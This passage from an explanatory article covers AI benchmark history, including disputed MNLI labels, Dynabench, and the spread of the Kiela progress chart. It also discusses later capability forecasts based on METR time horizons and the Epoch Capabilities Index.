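Disputed labels may also hold scores down. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI answers for which the largest Llama model was marked wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that 32 language models agreed with the human label on only 59.7% to 72.0% of a set of MNLI items. Adversarial NLI has stricter checks than MNLI, but its writers were also looking for borderline cases, and a model marked wrong on such a case may simply have read it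 differently.

### What became of the platform

In 2021, the Dynabench team also wanted to let researchers upload models for automatic scoring on speed and fairness as well as accuracy, and to let anyone set up a task. It pursued the first aim with Dynaboard later that year and the second with Dynatask in 2022. Dynabench also moved in 2022 to MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops tests for AI. In 2023, MLCommons used the platform for Adversarial Nibbler, a contest in which people wrote harmless-looking prompts that led image generators to produce unsafe pictures.

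Nie and colleagues intended Adversarial NLI to be a moving target, but it has become a fixed test. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the second round, from 2019, as one of its benchmarks for small language models.

Some newer tests also renew their items, mostly so that models can't have seen the answers in training. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, both from 2024, add recent questions for this reason. These questions aren't adversarial, because nobody selects them for having fooled a particular model.

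Researchers still use the adversarial approach, with language models now doing the work that people did. In *VAULT* (2025), one model writes inference items and three others check them. The items are meant to fool a small version of RoBERTa, which is well behind the leading systems of 2025. Replacing human checkers removes a safeguard, because models can make the same mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 of the MNLI items. Independent errors would produce far fewer such cases, though unusually difficult items could explain some of the excess.

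## Later versions of the chart and their use in forecasts

By 2023, Kiela thought the Dynabench chart was "hopelessly outdated". He published a new version with Tristan Thrush, Kawin Ethayarajh and Amanpreet Singh in the Contextual AI post that explains the formula. By then, scientists and journalists were using the original chart to show that AI progress was accelerating. The four cited a 2022 article in *Science* as an example.

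### The 2023 update

The new version keeps the formula and adds six tests of language models to the six old lines. Our World in Data files each test under a more general label:

| Added test | What a model has to do | Label at Our World in Data |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | Harder language tasks of the same kind as GLUE's | Nuanced language interpretation |
| HellaSwag | Predict how a described scene continues | Predictive reasoning |
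| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | General knowledge tests |
| GSM8K | Solve school-level word problems in arithmetic | Math problem-solving |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | Code generation |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Do tasks on which earlier models lagged behind people | Complex reasoning |

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* ranks Microsoft's DeBERTa first on SuperGLUE, a benchmark where systems had already passed the human score. DeBERTa's score of 90.3 is about +0.03 on the chart. This score is an average across tasks, so people could still be ahead on some of them.

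The newer curves were slightly less steep than those for SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE. Kiela and his co-authors attributed this to harder tests and to a change in how researchers ran them. Researchers had trained models like BERT on GLUE's own examples before testing them on it. In 2020 GPT-3 showed that a large language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and researchers began to test models with a few examples or none. This gives a model far less training on the task, so a slower rise on the newer tests doesn't mean that progress had slowed. The change also means that the old and new lines on the combined chart measure somewhat different things.

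The four wrote that HellaSwag was "basically solved" by 2023, and they named only BIG-Bench Hard as still lagging. Some lag was to be expected there, because its creators had picked its tasks for being ones that models did badly on. Models were probably still below the human line on MMLU too. GPT-4, the leading model that year, scored around 86% according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), while the test's creators had estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

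Leading models have since passed that estimate, scoring over 90% on MMLU according to the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report gives no current scores for the other five tests, and its chart of recent progress uses harder tests. One is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, some of which would take a leading mathematician days to solve. The best systems solved under 2% of the problems when FrontierMath came out in 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 25% a year later.

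### How the chart spread

Roser's December 2022 article for Our World in Data shows the chart on a scale where AI systems start at −100 and human performance is zero. The World Economic Forum (2022) republished the text and chart that month. At the time, the chart covered five "domains", such as handwriting recognition. Our World in Data switched to the 2023 version in April 2024 and hasn't updated it since, so the lines on one of the most accessible copies stop in 2023.

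The new labels changed the chart more than the new scale did. SQuAD 1.1 became "Reading comprehension" and GLUE became "Language understanding". The SQuAD 1.1 data show only that a system was better than crowdworkers at finding answers in Wikipedia passages, but a reader who sees a line called "Reading comprehension" above zero will naturally conclude that machines understand texts better than people do. Roser warned in an endnote that AI models can fail in surprising ways outside such tests, but people who see the chart on its own won't see that warning.

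In August 2023, TIME published a version of the chart in Henshall (2023), *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*. It put the starting score at zero and human performance at 100%, under the heading that AI was surpassing people at new tasks at an increasing rate. The percentages make the chart easier to read, but they are also easier to mistake for shares of human performance. BERT's GLUE score, −0.39 on the original chart, becomes 61% on TIME's scale because BERT had closed 61% of the original gap to human performance. Its actual score was 92% of the human score.

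In May 2024 the UK government published a version of the chart in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which experts nominated by 30 countries had helped to write. This version combined the six original lines with newer ones for MMLU, BIG-Bench, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition mathematics). The full report of January 2025 kept the six lines and the citation of the 2021 paper, and included a note that some of the early results came from systems built for a single purpose.

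These additions made the human line harder to interpret. On GLUE, zero represents the score of crowdworkers. On several of the newer tests it represents the score of experts, and for MATH the *International AI Safety Report* compares systems with a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Crossing zero is much harder on MATH than on GLUE, but the chart shows both crossings the same way.

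The capability chapters of the 2026 edition no longer include the chart. Bengio and colleagues instead use Epoch AI's collection of scores on four recent benchmarks and a graph of the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete.

### From the chart to a forecast

Roser and Henshall both used the chart in arguments that AI would keep improving, but neither argument depends much on the curves, which serve as evidence that more computing had led to more capable systems in the past. Roser followed the chart with a second one showing the computation used to train AI systems. This computation had doubled about every 20 months for six decades, then about every six months since 2010, and he saw no sign that the trend would end soon. Henshall argued that progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and quoted Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch, who expected computing power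 to keep growing fast for a while.

The one date in Roser's article, 2040, comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She estimated when developers could afford the training computation that might be needed to match the human brain, and gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2040. She didn't use benchmark scores in this comparison. Henshall gave no date for human-level AI. The international reports of 2024 and 2025 didn't derive one from the curves either, and the interim report warned that there was no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress.

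### Why the curves give no dates

One obstacle to extending the chart to 2030 is that every benchmark's line starts at −1. A system halfway up the GLUE line and a system halfway up the MMLU line are both at −0.5, but the chart doesn't show how much more capable the second one is. Joining the lines into a single long trend would require a common scale of difficulty.

Each line also has a ceiling. A perfect GLUE score of 100 is only +0.75 on the chart, so the GLUE line cannot rise above that, however much AI improves. Hard tests, in turn, cannot distinguish between weak models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. A single test can measure progress only over a limited range, and systems now often cross that range within months.

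A forecaster could instead extrapolate how long tests last, but that depends on how hard their creators make them, and nobody knows how hard the tests of 2030 will be. MNIST, from 1998, lasted about 18 years and GLUE, from 2018, about one. A straight line through those two points reaches zero in 2019, implying that systems would beat every later test before anyone published it. But MATH, from 2021, lasted about three years.

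### Time horizons

Forecasters have largely turned to two measures that avoid some of these problems. One comes from METR, a research non-profit, which measures tasks by how long they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. Professional engineers attempt each one, typically about four times, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid measurements, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

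AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times on their own. METR fits a curve to each system's results. The curve falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards zero on long ones, and the task length at which it crosses 50% is the system's time horizon. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes, so it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a professional four minutes.

Dated forecasts are possible because minutes and hours have a meaning outside the test. At a stricter success rate of 80%, Bengio and colleagues report a horizon of about 30 minutes that had been doubling every seven months. If that continued, AI systems could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030. But Bengio and colleagues caution that the tasks leave out complications of real software work, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others.

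Forecasts depend heavily on the trend chosen. Doubling every seven months is growth of about 3.3 times a year. After METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the online essay *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and took this to suggest artificial general intelligence within about three years. Three years of growth would take a 30-minute horizon to about 18 hours at the slower rate and about 500 hours at the faster one. The essay also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

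METR's tasks are becoming too easy for new systems, as GLUE's did. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. When a system succeeds at almost everything, its horizon depends on a few very long tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. Correcting one mistake in the fitting lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR's plot ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

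### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure puts many benchmarks on one scale, so that a new test can take over where an old one is exhausted. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the method, and Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It is a capability index: a statistical model places AI models and benchmarks on a single scale by fitting their scores. The formula, as given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

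expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. For example, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and the programming test WeirdML both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. The formula predicts that a model with a capability of 150 will score 72% on the first and 59% on the second.

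A computer program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best fit the known scores. The benchmarks are linked because many models have scores on several of them. If one model has scores on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another has scores on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the program can compare the two models through the medium benchmark. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

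The index doesn't use a human baseline, so it avoids disputes over whose scores should count as human-level, but it also can't show when AI reaches that level.

On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend gives about 4.4 units by October 2028. The researchers converted this figure into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, because few people can picture what a system at 4.4 units could do. They called the forecast naive because it does not account for what drives the trend. The conversion is also questionable, because it assumes that a relationship fitted to much shorter horizons still holds at 17 weeks.

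### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A common scale also makes it possible to test properly for acceleration. In April 2026, for Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers examined four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line;
- an index that they built from several mathematics tests;
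- an index that they built from WeirdML.

They fitted eight candidate curves to each. The simplest was a single straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. The remaining six allowed a break in the trend or an upward bend. The most extreme was a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

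A curve with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit past data better, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its error on the next six months of results, then added another data point and repeated this.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. The pair of lines predicted best across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the growth rate remains uncertain, and forecasts beyond a year or two depend heavily on which curve is used. Ho and colleagues had described capability growth as linear only months earlier, and their forecast for 2028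 is too low if the faster trend holds.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fit its data best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on these conditions in recent training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by being rewarded for correct answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The three measures are also not independent, because FrontierMath contributes to both the mathematics index and Epoch AI's general index.

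The finding provides little evidence about whether progress sped up between 1998 and 2021, the period the Dynabench chart covers. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 at the earliest, a year after the chart came out, and the change it found coincides with the first reasoning models in 2024.

### How much depends on modelling choices

Both scales rest on assumptions that their makers could have made differently. Ho and colleagues admit that one number can't really capture a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than the index predicted and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports different values for the same models when the index is refitted with more benchmarks, without eight that people find easy, and with human baselines included.

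A deeper problem is that test scores don't determine the distances between points on the index. Stretching the upper end of the index, along with the curves for the hardest tests, would leave every predicted score the same but make a straight trend bend upwards. Epoch AI excludes this by assuming that scores on every test follow the same basic S-shape. That is a reasonable simplification, but the scores alone don't prove it, and a finding of "acceleration" on the index partly depends on it.

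This objection applies less to time horizons, because people's working time is measured independently of the AI systems. But equal proportional increases in working time needn't be equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that they are, and their model predicted results left out of the fitting more accurately than METR's method did. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They didn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

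This probably doesn't account for the acceleration that Epoch AI found. GPT-4's time horizon of four minutes was in the range where small gains in ability raise the horizon quickly, while the best systems of 2025 were well beyond that range, at more than two hours. If other models that predate reasoning models were also in that range, the older trend looks faster than it really was, and the true acceleration in software tasks was larger than it appears from the time horizons.
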